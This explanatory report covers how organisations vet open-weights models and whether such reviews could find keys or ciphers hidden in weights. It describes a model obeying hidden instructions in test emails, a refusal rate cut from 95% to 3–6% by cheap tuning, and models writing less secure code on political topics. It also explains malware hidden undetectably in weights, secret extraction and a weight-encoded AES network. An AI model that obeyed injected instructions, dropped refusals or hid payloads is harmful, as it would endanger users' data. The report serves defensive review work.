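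A tool can identify a license correctly and still put it in a misleading category. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under a "Modified MIT License", which adds the condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display "Kimi K2". ScanCode LicenseDB includes the full text in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* but categorizes the license as "Permissive". RedMonk considers such modified licenses neither MIT nor open source. A company that automatically approves permissive licenses would therefore miss the display requirement.

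With Kimi K3, Moonshot AI stopped calling its license "modified MIT" and added a rule for companies that sell access to models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the company consistently calls the model "open weight" rather than "open source". A reviewer who approved Kimi K2 would need to read the new license before upgrading.

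## How organizations and governments review models before use

A license check is usually one step in an intake review, where an organization decides whether its staff may use a model for a particular purpose. Two institutions publish their steps in detail. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has a guide for staff who want to download a language model. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* is a checklist for using such models with university data or systems.

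### From request to approval

Suppose a university office wants to summarize student emails with Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A volunteer has published a 4-bit GGUF version on the Hugging Face Hub. The table combines the two institutions' steps. The results shown for this request are invented.

| Step | Evidence the reviewers accept | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A written note of the purpose, users, data, machine and connected tools (LLNL) | Summaries for five staff on one server; the emails contain personal data |
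| Supplier | Verified status on the registry, upload history, a matching website and mentions elsewhere (Oxford); country of origin (LLNL) | The volunteer is unverified but has years of uploads; the base model is Chinese |
| Source and version | The official address, and a commit hash or release tag (both) | The office records the exact commit |
| Files and scans | A safe format and no harmful payload in scans (Oxford); a check of GGUF metadata (LLNL) | The scan is clean, and a reviewer reads the chat template |
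| Integrity | Checksums that match the original source (Oxford) | They match the volunteer's page |
| License | License text that allows the intended use (both) | Apache 2.0, so the use is allowed |
| Behavior | Saved prompts and results from a fixed set of tests (Oxford) | The model obeys instructions hidden in 2 of 50 test emails |
| Approval | A named owner, stated use, version, risk rating and review date (Oxford) | Approved for summaries only, with no ability to send email |

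The approval covers one use because the same model can be safe in one job and dangerous in another. A model that follows a hidden instruction might write a bad summary, but if it could also send email, it might forward a student's messages to a stranger. LLNL requires staff to seek further advice before they share a model with other users or connect it to tools whose permissions they can't limit.

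Oxford tells staff to run ModelScan on every model file and Picklescan on pickle files, but ModelScan is made for pickle and TensorFlow formats, so a clean result is weak evidence that a GGUF file is safe. LLNL handles GGUF files better. It warns staff that these files contain content that software interprets, and tells them to examine the metadata.

Similarly, the checksums show only that the office has the file the volunteer published, not that the volunteer made it faithfully from Alibaba's model. Oxford does warn against re-uploaded copies that nobody has validated separately. Neither institution requires a digital signature on the model, which is understandable because so few models have one.

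LLNL is stricter about where a model comes from. Guidance from the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, bars staff from putting DeepSeek models on any device that can reach the department's network. LLNL also warns that a permitted model may have been trained on the output of a banned one, which a reviewer would struggle to detect.

Both institutions want staff to run models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to data and networks. This reduces the damage malicious code can do, but it has no effect on a key stored in the weights, because the key runs no code and needs no network connection.

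Oxford tests model behavior more thoroughly than LLNL. Its reviewers try to make the model ignore its safety rules, invent facts or leak sensitive data, and they keep the results as evidence for the risk assessment. LLNL's guide has no such step. Government advice has become more like Oxford's approach. In March 2026, agencies from eight countries revised their joint guidance on AI supply chains. The Australian Signals Directorate's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new advice on testing whether models behave as expected.

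Before approving anything, Oxford's reviewers must answer three questions:

1. Can they trace where the model came from and what it was trained on?
2. Has it behaved acceptably in realistic tests, including deliberate attacks?
3. Is there a named owner, a documented version and a review date?

A "no" to any question on the checklist pauses the process. Taken literally, the first question would rule out most well-known open-weights models, because their developers describe the training data only in general terms. Reviewers presumably accept a general description, but the checklist doesn't define how much detail is enough.

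### What US agencies have to ask suppliers

In September 2022, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*. In it, OMB told federal agencies to get a written statement from a software producer before using its product. In this self-attestation, the producer confirmed that it followed NIST's secure development practices.

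A producer that couldn't attest to a practice had to identify it, explain how it was reducing the risk, and plan a fix. Agencies could instead accept a report from an approved outside assessor, including for open source software. They could also ask for a software bill of materials or results from tools that check source code for vulnerabilities.

M-22-18 covered model weights only indirectly. OMB defined software as including firmware, operating systems, applications, cloud services and products containing software. A company selling a chatbot would have had to attest to how it developed the software, but not to what was in the weights. A weights file downloaded on its own doesn't clearly fit the definition. Even if it did, the agency would have needed either an outside assessment or a statement from the publisher, with which it might have no contract.

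On January 23, 2026, OMB rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memorandum, calling the process they created "unproven and burdensome". The replacement, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05, 2026), leaves each agency to decide what assurance it needs. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may keep using the attestation form, and may write contracts that require a bill of materials on request.

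M-26-05 allows agencies to demand software bills of materials but does not require them to, although Ngo, a Microsoft employee writing for the software industry group SAFECode, describes it as requiring organizations to track components with them. *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the result as a shift from uniform requirements to a decentralized approach. A company selling to several agencies may therefore have to answer different questions for each.

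For higher-risk purchases, NIST suggests that agencies look beyond the supplier's own statements, using site visits, outside assessments, continuous monitoring and reviews of the product's technical security controls. An assessor could in principle examine a model's weights as part of such a review, but NIST doesn't mention this in its suggestions.

Neither memorandum mentions AI, model weights or cryptography. The omission is less significant in M-26-05, which is barely two pages long and names few specific checks of any kind. An agency that considered hidden keys a serious risk could require a search for them under its own policy. OMB has separate AI policies, and the White House list of memoranda includes one on public trust in AI, M-26-04.

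CISA covers open-weights models separately from ordinary open source software, according to *CISA releases open source security guidance for federal agencies*, a blog post by the company Paubox. Paubox says this is because a license to use a model doesn't ensure that an agency can verify what is inside it.

Agencies and companies probably can't rely on the government to test open-weights models for them. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review for AI models apparently excludes those with open weights, both American and Chinese, though little about the program is public. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for including them.

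### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weights models. For the report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees also held classified briefings and closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and researchers. The House Select Committee on China's press release *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry into the models' origin, data and training, and into how companies acquire them.

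The strongest evidence is about how widely companies use the models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so payments to developers would be a poor measure of how much they use the models.

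*Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading repository for open models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company can download a model many times or download it once and use it heavily.

The chairmen compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove that equipment. DoorDash's evidence fits this comparison badly. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

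The chairmen's better argument is that models are hard to trace. Inspectors can find a radio on a cell tower, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Cursor, for example, launched Composer 2 without mentioning its Chinese base model.

There is less evidence that the models have harmed the companies using them. According to IANS, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Their investigators also cite public reports that a hacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach South Korean banks, and an assessment of the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The model normally refused about 95% of harmful requests, but an estimated $4,400 of work reduced that to between 3% and 6%, Bot Mutiny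 reports. These examples are reasons to worry about powerful models being public, but a company doesn't become safer from such attackers by choosing a different model for customer service.

Bot Mutiny reports that, in research the committees cite, some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An intake reviewer who tested a coding model only on ordinary programming tasks would miss this.

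The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- start an American open-weights AI initiative
- set a standard for recording where models come from
- create an AI bill of materials
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

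The proposed federal ban has a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the chairmen also want the government to give American open-weights developers access to federal computing resources.

Cursor's customers would have learned about the Chinese base model from a bill of materials, provided that Anysphere filled it in truthfully. A country-based ban wouldn't address Campbell's concern, because the suppliers in that threat model include American contractors and a company's own employees.

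None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the report and predicted that companies would ignore security to save money. In August, while the inquiry was still under way, industry experts had told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026) that the questions to DoorDash were politically driven and would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

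The administration may prefer a milder measure. According to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, the administration was considering making companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. This would discourage use without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing.

### What EU law requires

Two EU laws from 2024 affect the documents a reviewer can expect. The AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices.

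Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation of the model's architecture, number of parameters, license, training process and data. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

Many open-weights developers are exempt from both duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. It probably doesn't cover a model with a license like Kimi K3's either, because that license requires some large companies to get separate permission. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of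 the training content. A reviewer may therefore get less documentation for an open-weights model than for a closed one, but can examine the weights.

The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to the old American approach, but it makes the bill of materials compulsory. Manufacturers must list at least a product's top-level dependencies (the components it uses directly) in machine-readable form. They must also take care that third-party components, including open source ones, don't make the product insecure. Most of these duties begin in December 2027.

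The list may not have to include a model, because the Act defines software as computer code and a safetensors file contains only numbers. The manufacturer still has to assess the security of the whole product, including the model, but could perhaps list the library that loads the weights and omit the weights. Ngo warns that ordinary software bills of materials may leave out weights, training data and model settings. For a model from another developer, Ngo suggests building a separate AI list from the model card, code and configuration files.

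### Whether any of these reviews ask about keys

Campbell claims that procurement reviews examine a model's license and provenance but don't search it for cryptographic content. That search is indeed missing from the institutional checklists, the two OMB memoranda and the EU duties described above. But Campbell understates what careful reviewers do check, since Oxford also tests behavior and scans files.

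The eight-country guidance comes closest to an exception. The New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, one edition of that guidance, lists four risks to models: malicious code in saved files, tampering with the model, hidden malware, and inputs designed to fool the model. It gives organizations a question to ask suppliers about hidden malware: "How do you ensure a model is not hiding malware?"

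| Text | Closest question to "Are there keys or ciphers in the weights?" |
|---|---|
| LLNL's guide | What code or templates will run with the model? |
| Oxford's checklist | Do scanners detect a harmful payload? |
| M-22-18 | Have tools checked the source code for vulnerabilities? (Only if the agency asked) |
| M-26-05 | None; each agency sets its own requirements |
| Eight-country guidance | Is the model hiding malware, including in its weights? |
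| EU AI Act | Has anyone tampered with the model? (For high-risk systems) |
| Cyber Resilience Act | What components does the product contain, and are they secure? |

The malware question is a precedent because it covers harmful content hidden in weights, where antivirus software may not look. To answer it fully, a supplier would have to examine the weights as well as the code around them. But hidden malware has to be reassembled and run by a program that a scanner may catch, while a hidden key doesn't need such a program to accompany the model.

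The guidance recommends defenses such as using file formats that can't run code and choosing reputable suppliers. Neither rules out a hidden key, since even a reputable supplier may have a dishonest employee.

Campbell also writes that joint advisories from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand cover models under provisions designed for executable software. That description doesn't fit the March 2026 guidance, which all five countries support and which has separate chapters on models and software. However, the guidance doesn't list keys or ciphers among the risks to models.

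To close the gap, Campbell wants federal buyers to require a list of any cryptographic content in a model's weights. The rule wouldn't ban such content. A supplier who hid a key on purpose would leave it off the list, so Campbell proposes that a separate scanning authority examine the weights and sign each entry.

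## How cryptography is inventoried in ordinary software

Campbell's proposed list of cryptographic content in weights would extend work that US agencies already have to do for the rest of their software. The agencies are replacing RSA, elliptic curves and other methods that a large quantum computer could break. To do this, they first have to search for all the cryptography they use, a step called cryptographic discovery.

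The work is going slowly. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, assessed 24 agencies on three practices for preparing the switch. None had fully carried them out, partly because they lacked cryptography experts and a process for building an inventory. GAO issued a restricted version of the report in September 2025, so some agencies may have made progress since.

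### Harvest now, decrypt later

Finding this cryptography is urgent partly because attackers may record encrypted data today and decrypt it with a future quantum computer, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) described adversaries as already collecting encrypted communications, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

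The attack works because most secure connections use two kinds of cryptography. The two computers first use a public-key method to agree on a secret key, then encrypt their messages with a symmetric cipher such as AES. An eavesdropper who records everything can later use a quantum computer to recover the secret key from the first step, without having to break the symmetric cipher.

*Architecture-Derived CBOMs for Cryptographic Migration* (Hirsch and Raab, 2026) includes three numbers in its method for assessing risk. X is how many years the data must stay secret, Y is how many years the organization needs to replace its cryptography, and Z is how many years until a capable quantum computer exists. The usual rule is that the organization has a problem if X + Y is greater than Z.

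Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 15 years, the hospital needs five years to switch, and the quantum computer arrives in 12. A record sent in late 2031, just before the switch is complete, should stay secret until 2046, but an eavesdropper could read it from 2038.

Nobody knows Z. According to GAO, most industry experts expect such a machine, possibly as soon as the 2030s, but their estimates vary widely.

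### Reading source code

The most direct way to find cryptography is to read the source code. For example, a Ruby program might contain `OpenSSL::Cipher.new("aes-128-gcm")`. A scanner breaks the code down into function calls, recognizes this one and records that the program uses AES-128. It can also search configuration files for settings such as a protocol version, and dependency lists for the names of cryptographic libraries.

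In *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them*, Näther and Hirsch (2026) built a scanner of this kind, called Crypsy, and tested it on files containing 197 known uses of cryptography. Crypsy found 130 of them, or 66%, and reported 20 others that didn't match the answer key. Of the 67 misses, 43 were differences in counting, because Crypsy reports a Ruby cipher once while the answer key counts every call to it. Excluding those 43, Crypsy found 84%.

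They then ran Crypsy on ten services of their own, including GitLab and Mastodon. It scanned 57,610 files in under six minutes and found 370 cryptographic items, 52 of which need post-quantum replacements. It found everything the researchers had listed by hand beforehand, but their list was incomplete, so the number of items it missed is unknown.

Crypsy also outperformed an existing tool, CBOMkit, on Go code, finding 89% of the items to CBOMkit's 54%. The gap narrowed to 91% against 65% when the researchers counted only the libraries CBOMkit is meant to cover. They wrote both Crypsy and the test, which probably helped Crypsy's score.

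A source scanner can't identify an algorithm that the program selects at run time, for instance from a user's settings. It also needs rules for each programming language, and Crypsy has rules only for Ruby and Go. A scanner also can't read source code that a supplier keeps private.

### Matching patterns in compiled programs

When an organization has only the compiled program, it can search the program's bytes for known cryptographic patterns. Many AES implementations, for example, contain a fixed table of 256 values that begins 63 7c 77 7b in hexadecimal. Others use the processor's built-in AES instructions, which are also easy to recognize.

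This method can miss a program that calculates the table's values instead of storing them, or one that stays compressed until it runs. It also can't recognize a cipher that nobody has described before. Näther and Hirsch mention a tool called Where's Crypto? that instead maps how data moves from one operation to the next and looks for structures typical of ciphers. It can therefore find some ciphers that a company invented for itself.

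### Observing network connections

Computers reveal part of their cryptography when they set up a secure connection. In TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, the user's computer sends a list of the algorithm combinations it supports, and the server picks one. If the server replies with the code 13 02, the connection will use AES-256 with the hash function SHA-384.

A network scanner can record that choice without access to the software on either machine, so it works on sealed appliances and cloud services. It shows what they actually use. But it can't detect encrypted files on a disk, connections that don't occur during the scan, or a second layer of encryption inside the first.

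### Listing certificates and key stores

Organizations also list the certificates on their servers and the keys in their key stores, the files or devices that hold keys. Each certificate records its algorithm and expiry date, so this part of the inventory is fairly easy to automate, but it can be very large. *Rethinking CBOM*, an article on PostQuantum.com, puts the number of certificates in a typical Windows environment at 80,000 to 500,000.

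A cryptographic inventory is useful even if quantum computers never arrive. In December 2018, a certificate in Ericsson's network software expired without anyone noticing, and mobile networks failed in 11 countries. In Britain, 32 million O2 customers lost service for most of a day.

The method finds keys only where people normally keep them. It misses keys stored offline, in files the scanner can't reach, or in an unknown format.

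No single product found every instance of vulnerable cryptography in tests by NIST and its industry partners, according to *Rethinking CBOM*. Organizations therefore have to combine methods and do some of the work by hand. In 2024 CISA concluded that software could collect only three of the nine items that agencies had to report about each system.

### The cryptographic bill of materials

Tools need a common format to use each other's results. The main one is the cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) in CycloneDX, a standard that some organizations also use for AI bills of materials. CycloneDX added the CBOM in version 1.6 (April 2024), based on earlier work at IBM.

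OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to CBOM* sorts cryptographic assets into algorithms, protocols, certificates and "related" material. The last group includes keys, passwords and random seeds, and has a category for material of unknown type. A shortened entry for an algorithm and its key might look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "name": "AES-128-GCM",
    "bom-ref": "aes-1",
    "type": "cryptographic-asset",
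    "cryptoProperties": {
      "assetType": "algorithm",
      "algorithmProperties": {
        "primitive": "ae",
        "algorithmFamily": "AES",
        "nistQuantumSecurityLevel": 1
      }
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "backup-key",
    "bom-ref": "key-1",
    "type": "cryptographic-asset",
    "cryptoProperties": {
      "assetType": "related-crypto-material",
      "relatedCryptoMaterialProperties": {
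        "type": "secret-key",
        "size": 128,
        "state": "active",
        "algorithmRef": "aes-1"
      }
    }
  }
]
```

The entry describes the key without revealing it, and the last property, `algorithmRef`, links the key to the algorithm above it. "ae" stands for authenticated encryption, which hides data and reveals tampering. The quantum security level is 1 for AES-128 and 0 for RSA, which a quantum computer could break.

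A key's state shows its stage in the key's life cycle. If somebody steals the backup key, its owner can change the state from "active" to "compromised", and software that reads the list can then stop using the key. Other properties record when the key expires and what protects it.

A CBOM also records how assets depend on each other, using two kinds of link. The web server nginx, for example, "depends on" the library libssl, which "provides" the protocol TLS 1.2. The distinction matters because a library may include many algorithms that a program never uses. An organization that treated them all as in use would waste time replacing some of them.

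Version 1.7, released in October 2025, made the names more consistent. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v1.7 Released* announces a standard list of algorithm families and another of elliptic curves. The `algorithmFamily` property in the example comes from this version, and the AES entry in the guide's first edition doesn't have it. Version 1.7 also lets tools record the source of each piece of information in an inventory, which helps when several tools have contributed to it.

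Standard names don't prevent mistakes. One example in the guide's second edition puts ML-KEM-768, a method for agreeing on keys, in ML-DSA, a family of signature algorithms. A tool that sorted assets by family would put ML-KEM-768 in the wrong group.

Hirsch and Raab argue more broadly that a CBOM made by a scanner seldom explains why a system uses a particular algorithm or what would break if somebody replaced it. They propose building the CBOM from a review of the system's design, but they have tried this only on an illustrative example.

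### What the US government requires

The federal instructions have changed a great deal since 2022, and the newest ones date from June 2026.

| Document | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum 10 (May 2022) | Sets a goal of reducing quantum risk as far as feasible by 2035 | OMB still cites it, but newer documents set earlier deadlines |
| M-23-02 (November 2022) | Tells agencies to submit an inventory by May 2023, then every year until 2035 or until newer guidance replaces it | M-26-15 appears to be that newer guidance |
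| NIST SP 1800-38 (from 2023) | Gives practical advice on the switch; volume B covers discovery | Voluntary guidance, first published as a preliminary draft |
| Executive Order 14412 (June 2026) | Sets deadlines of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures in the most important systems | In force |
| M-26-15 (June 2026) | Tells agencies how to plan and carry out the switch | In force |

OMB, which also wrote M-26-15, asked in M-23-02 only about systems that create or exchange keys, encrypt connections, or make and check signatures. A key stored unused in a model's weights does none of these things. A network that computes AES might count as a software implementation of an algorithm, but M-23-02 would cover it only if somebody used it for one of these purposes.

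The newer instructions, OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (M-26-15, 2026), are broader and call for a continuously updated inventory of all cryptographic assets. Agencies are to use automated tools where possible, and the memo names three kinds: software that analyzes bills of materials, tests that look for cryptographic functions in code, and network scanners. The results go into a central CBOM.

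Agencies had until October 22, 2026 to submit their plans. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government, says in its summary *What OMB M-26-15 Means for Federal Migration* (2026) that the plans must name the methods and automated tools used for the inventory. This should make gaps easier to notice, since OMB can check which kinds of files an agency's tools read.

The plans must also follow NIST's guidance on which standards to replace and with what. NIST completed that guidance in October 2026 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*).

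M-26-15's table of algorithms that quantum computers threaten names only public-key methods. AES isn't among them, although a line below the table advises agencies, without explanation, to avoid "symmetric-key-based protocols". An agency that found AES in a model's weights would therefore have a reason to record it but no clear instruction to replace it. An RSA private key in the weights would be a clearer case for replacement.

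CISA has not yet published the minimum elements of a CBOM, meaning its required fields. Executive Order 14412 (Federal Register, 2026) gives the agency 270 days to do so, which makes them due by March 19, 2027. The fields must allow software to assess the cryptography that a "hardware or software element" uses. CISA could specify that this phrase includes model weights, or leave the question open.

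### Why these methods miss a cipher in the weights

Suppose two programs each encrypt a 16-byte message with AES. The first calls a cryptographic library. The second passes the message through a neural network, like the one Campbell built, that computes the same result.

| Method | What it finds in the first program | What it finds in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Source code scan | A call to the library's AES function | Code that loads a file and multiplies matrices |
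| Search of the compiled program | The AES table or AES instructions | The same multiplication routines that run a chatbot |
| Network scan | Only the connection the program uses | Only the connection the program uses |
| List of certificates and keys | The key, if it is in a key store | Nothing, because the key is in the weights |

The second program's code doesn't show that the program encrypts, because it does the same layer-by-layer arithmetic for every model of that design. If somebody replaced the weights with those of a model that sorts customer complaints, the same code would sort complaints instead of encrypting.

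Searching the weight file for the AES table doesn't solve the problem either, because the file stores numbers differently. The table's first four bytes, 63 7c 77 7b, stand for 99, 124, 119 and 123. As weights in the common 16-bit floating-point format, those numbers become 5630 57c0 5770 57b0. A scanner could look for that pattern too, but whoever built the network could change the stored bytes without changing the calculation by halving all four weights and doubling the result in the next layer. They could also avoid the table and build that step of AES from simpler operations.

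Crypsy opens certificate files to read their contents, but it identifies key files by their names and locations, for example by the file extension that the program PuTTY uses for private keys. It therefore would not search `model.safetensors` for a key.

### Whether any standard or tool includes weights

None of the three kinds of tool named in M-26-15 reads model weights. Analyzing a bill of materials could show that a system contains a model, but not what the model computes.

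The CBOM format could record cryptography found in a model today. CycloneDX has a component type for models, so an organization could list a model as a component that "provides" AES, as it would a library. But the format only describes assets that somebody has already found. Näther and Hirsch point out that version 1.7 doesn't define how to look for them.

Their own categories have a similar gap. They define key material by its purpose rather than its file format, so a key stored in a tensor would count, but their scanner covers source code, configuration, dependency lists and recognized cryptographic files.

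The closest existing advice is in a factsheet that CISA, the NSA and NIST published in August 2023. The agencies warn that discovery tools may miss cryptography embedded inside a product and advise organizations to ask the vendor for a list of it. A company could ask a model's developer for a similar list, though it would again be relying on the supplier's word.

At least one research team has searched weight files for cryptographic keys. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (November 2026), a study of the models that Apple installs on its devices, counted 687 blocks of weights totaling about 763 megabytes. Its software examined 64-kilobyte samples and found no key material in them. If the software took one sample from each block, it read less than 6% of the data, so a 16-byte key could easily have been in the rest.

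The study also shows that carelessly hiding data in a model's weights can visibly change its predictions. When the researchers changed 16 bytes (the length of an AES-128 key) in one model's weights, its prediction flipped for seven of eight test inputs. However, they chose those bytes to change the output, and a language model with billions of weights would be much less sensitive to a random change of that size.

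## How keys and ciphers can be present in model weights

A key or cipher can get into a model's weights in three ways. The model may memorize a secret from its training data. Someone may store data in the weights, using them like a disk. Or someone may choose the weights so that the network computes a cipher.

| | Memorized secret | Stored data | Built-in cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it gets there | By accident, during training | Someone changes the weights | Someone calculates the weights |
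| Where the key is | Spread over many weights | Wherever that person put it | In Campbell's network, in the biases of certain layers |
| How to use it | Prompt the model until it writes the key | Read it from the file, knowing the method | Read the biases, or let the network encrypt |
| Evidence so far | Keys recovered from released models | Examples built by researchers | Examples built by researchers |

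### Secrets memorized from training data

The web contains many working keys. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned one archive of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many AI developers train on. The archive contained 11,908 different keys and passwords that still worked, and about one page in 970 had at least one of them. About 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. The title slightly overstates the result, because Leon scanned Common Crawl, not DeepSeek's own training data.

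A secret in the training data doesn't necessarily end up in the weights. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, mostly by picking up patterns. A random key has no pattern, so the model can only predict it by memorizing it. Memorization is more likely if the key appears many times in the training data.

Developers try to remove secrets from training data before training. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI models for programming, they can train a detector, scan all the data with it and mask what it finds, but no detector catches everything.

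*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,076 real secrets recovered from five open models for writing code. Models often invent keys that look genuine, so the researchers checked each one by trying it on the service or searching for it on GitHub. The models also assigned different token probabilities to real and invented keys. When StarCoder2 wrote a real Google key, it gave the first few tokens lower probabilities, but by the tenth it gave the correct token a probability above 0.9. For many invented keys, the probability at that point ranged from 0 to 0.9.

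In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on programs containing known keys, 100 for each of five online services. When asked to complete similar programs, the models returned an average of 28 to 44 keys per service. They returned 51 to 59 of the Google keys but only 4 to 14 of the OpenAI keys. The set of programs was small, and an ordinary training run on trillions of tokens would probably leave a much smaller share of its secrets in the weights.

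Zhao and colleagues also tested three models that people use: Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They give six examples of keys that these models returned, all of which also appeared in public code on GitHub. For ethical reasons they didn't try the keys, so some may have expired.

Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, report a larger number, an average of 92.6 confirmed leaks per model across five commercial models. But they count names, email addresses and medical details along with passwords and keys, so the figure doesn't show how many keys leaked. They confirmed leaks by finding matches on GitHub. A match is weaker evidence of a leak for an email address than for a key, because a model can guess a plausible address.

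### How to tell memorization from guessing

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose comparing texts from a model's training data with similar texts that were not in that data. In a test on Wikipedia, the model OLMo 2 correctly completed the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of new passages, which it can't have memorized. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore probably good guessing.

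A company could use the same idea to check whether an open-weights model has memorized one of its keys. It would generate 99 random keys in the same format and calculate the probability that the model gives to each of the 100 keys after the same lines of code. If the model hasn't memorized the real key, that key has only a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest probability. With 9,999 random keys, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. This works well with open weights because anyone who has them can calculate the probabilities. The company has to know the key already, so the test can't find unknown ones.

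Prompting a model many times without getting a key doesn't show that the key is absent. Cooper and colleagues found that even a 10⁻²⁷ probability of generating a passage from a book could be evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized it. At a billion attempts per second, the model would take about 30 billion years on average to produce such a passage.

Nie et al. and Zhao et al. looked mostly for API keys, which identify a customer to an online service and don't encrypt anything. A model could memorize an encryption key from public code in the same way. Large language models have probably memorized the example key in FIPS 197, the AES standard, because programmers often copy it into their tests. That key is harmless, but a tool that searches for memorized keys could still report it.

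A key that a model memorized from the public web was already exposed, and its owner should replace it in any case. Fine-tuning on a company's private code is riskier because, if the company then publishes the model, the weights may be the only public copy of a key in that code.

### Data stored in the weights

Models tolerate small changes to their weights, which is why quantization works. This tolerance also lets someone use part of the weights to hide data unrelated to the model's task, a form of steganography.

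Researchers first showed this with malware. StegoNet, published in 2020, stored malware in the least significant bits of the weights. The network didn't use the stored data in its calculations, so, as Campbell explains, replacing the data with random bits would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

SRI, a research institute in California, reports in *A new security threat to AI models* that antivirus software could easily detect early examples of malware hidden in model weights. One of its scientists helped develop a later method, MaleficNet. Models carrying malware hidden this way performed their normal tasks about as well as before, and neither the antivirus programs nor the statistical tests that the researchers tried detected the malware. SRI calls it "virtually undetectable", but the researchers could only test the tools available at the time.

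Keys need much less space than most malware. Post-quantum private keys are longer than AES keys, and Campbell gives 3,168 bytes for ML-KEM-1024 and 4,896 bytes for ML-DSA-87. Even the ML-DSA-87 key would take up only about 0.00003% of a 16-gigabyte model. Whether a stored key survives fine-tuning or quantization depends on the storage method.

### A network that computes AES

Campbell's network contains a key and also encrypts with it. The user enters a 16-byte message as 128 zeros and ones, and the network's 128 outputs are the AES-128 encryption of that message.

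Gerault and colleagues report that repeated attempts to train a network to encrypt with AES, using messages and their encryptions as examples, have all failed. The network can memorize the examples but can't encrypt a new message, because a good cipher leaves no simple pattern to learn. Campbell instead calculated every weight from the definition of AES.

Gerault and colleagues had built and attacked AES-128 networks before Campbell's work, which doesn't cite them. Schneier drew attention to their networks in February 2025 in *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems*. Campbell's work is new mainly in how it puts the key in the biases and in its argument about what this means for people who download models.

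### How ReLU units tell odd from even

AES relies heavily on XOR (exclusive or). The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. For a longer list of bits, the XOR is 1 if the number of ones is odd. A network can easily add up the bits, but it then has to work out the sum's parity (whether it is odd or even).

For sums from 0 to 3, Campbell uses four ReLU units, which subtract 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively from the sum and replace any negative result with 0. The next layer multiplies the four results by 1, −2, 2 and −2 respectively and adds the products.

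| Sum of the bits | Outputs of the four units | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2 − 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3 − 4 + 2 | 1 |

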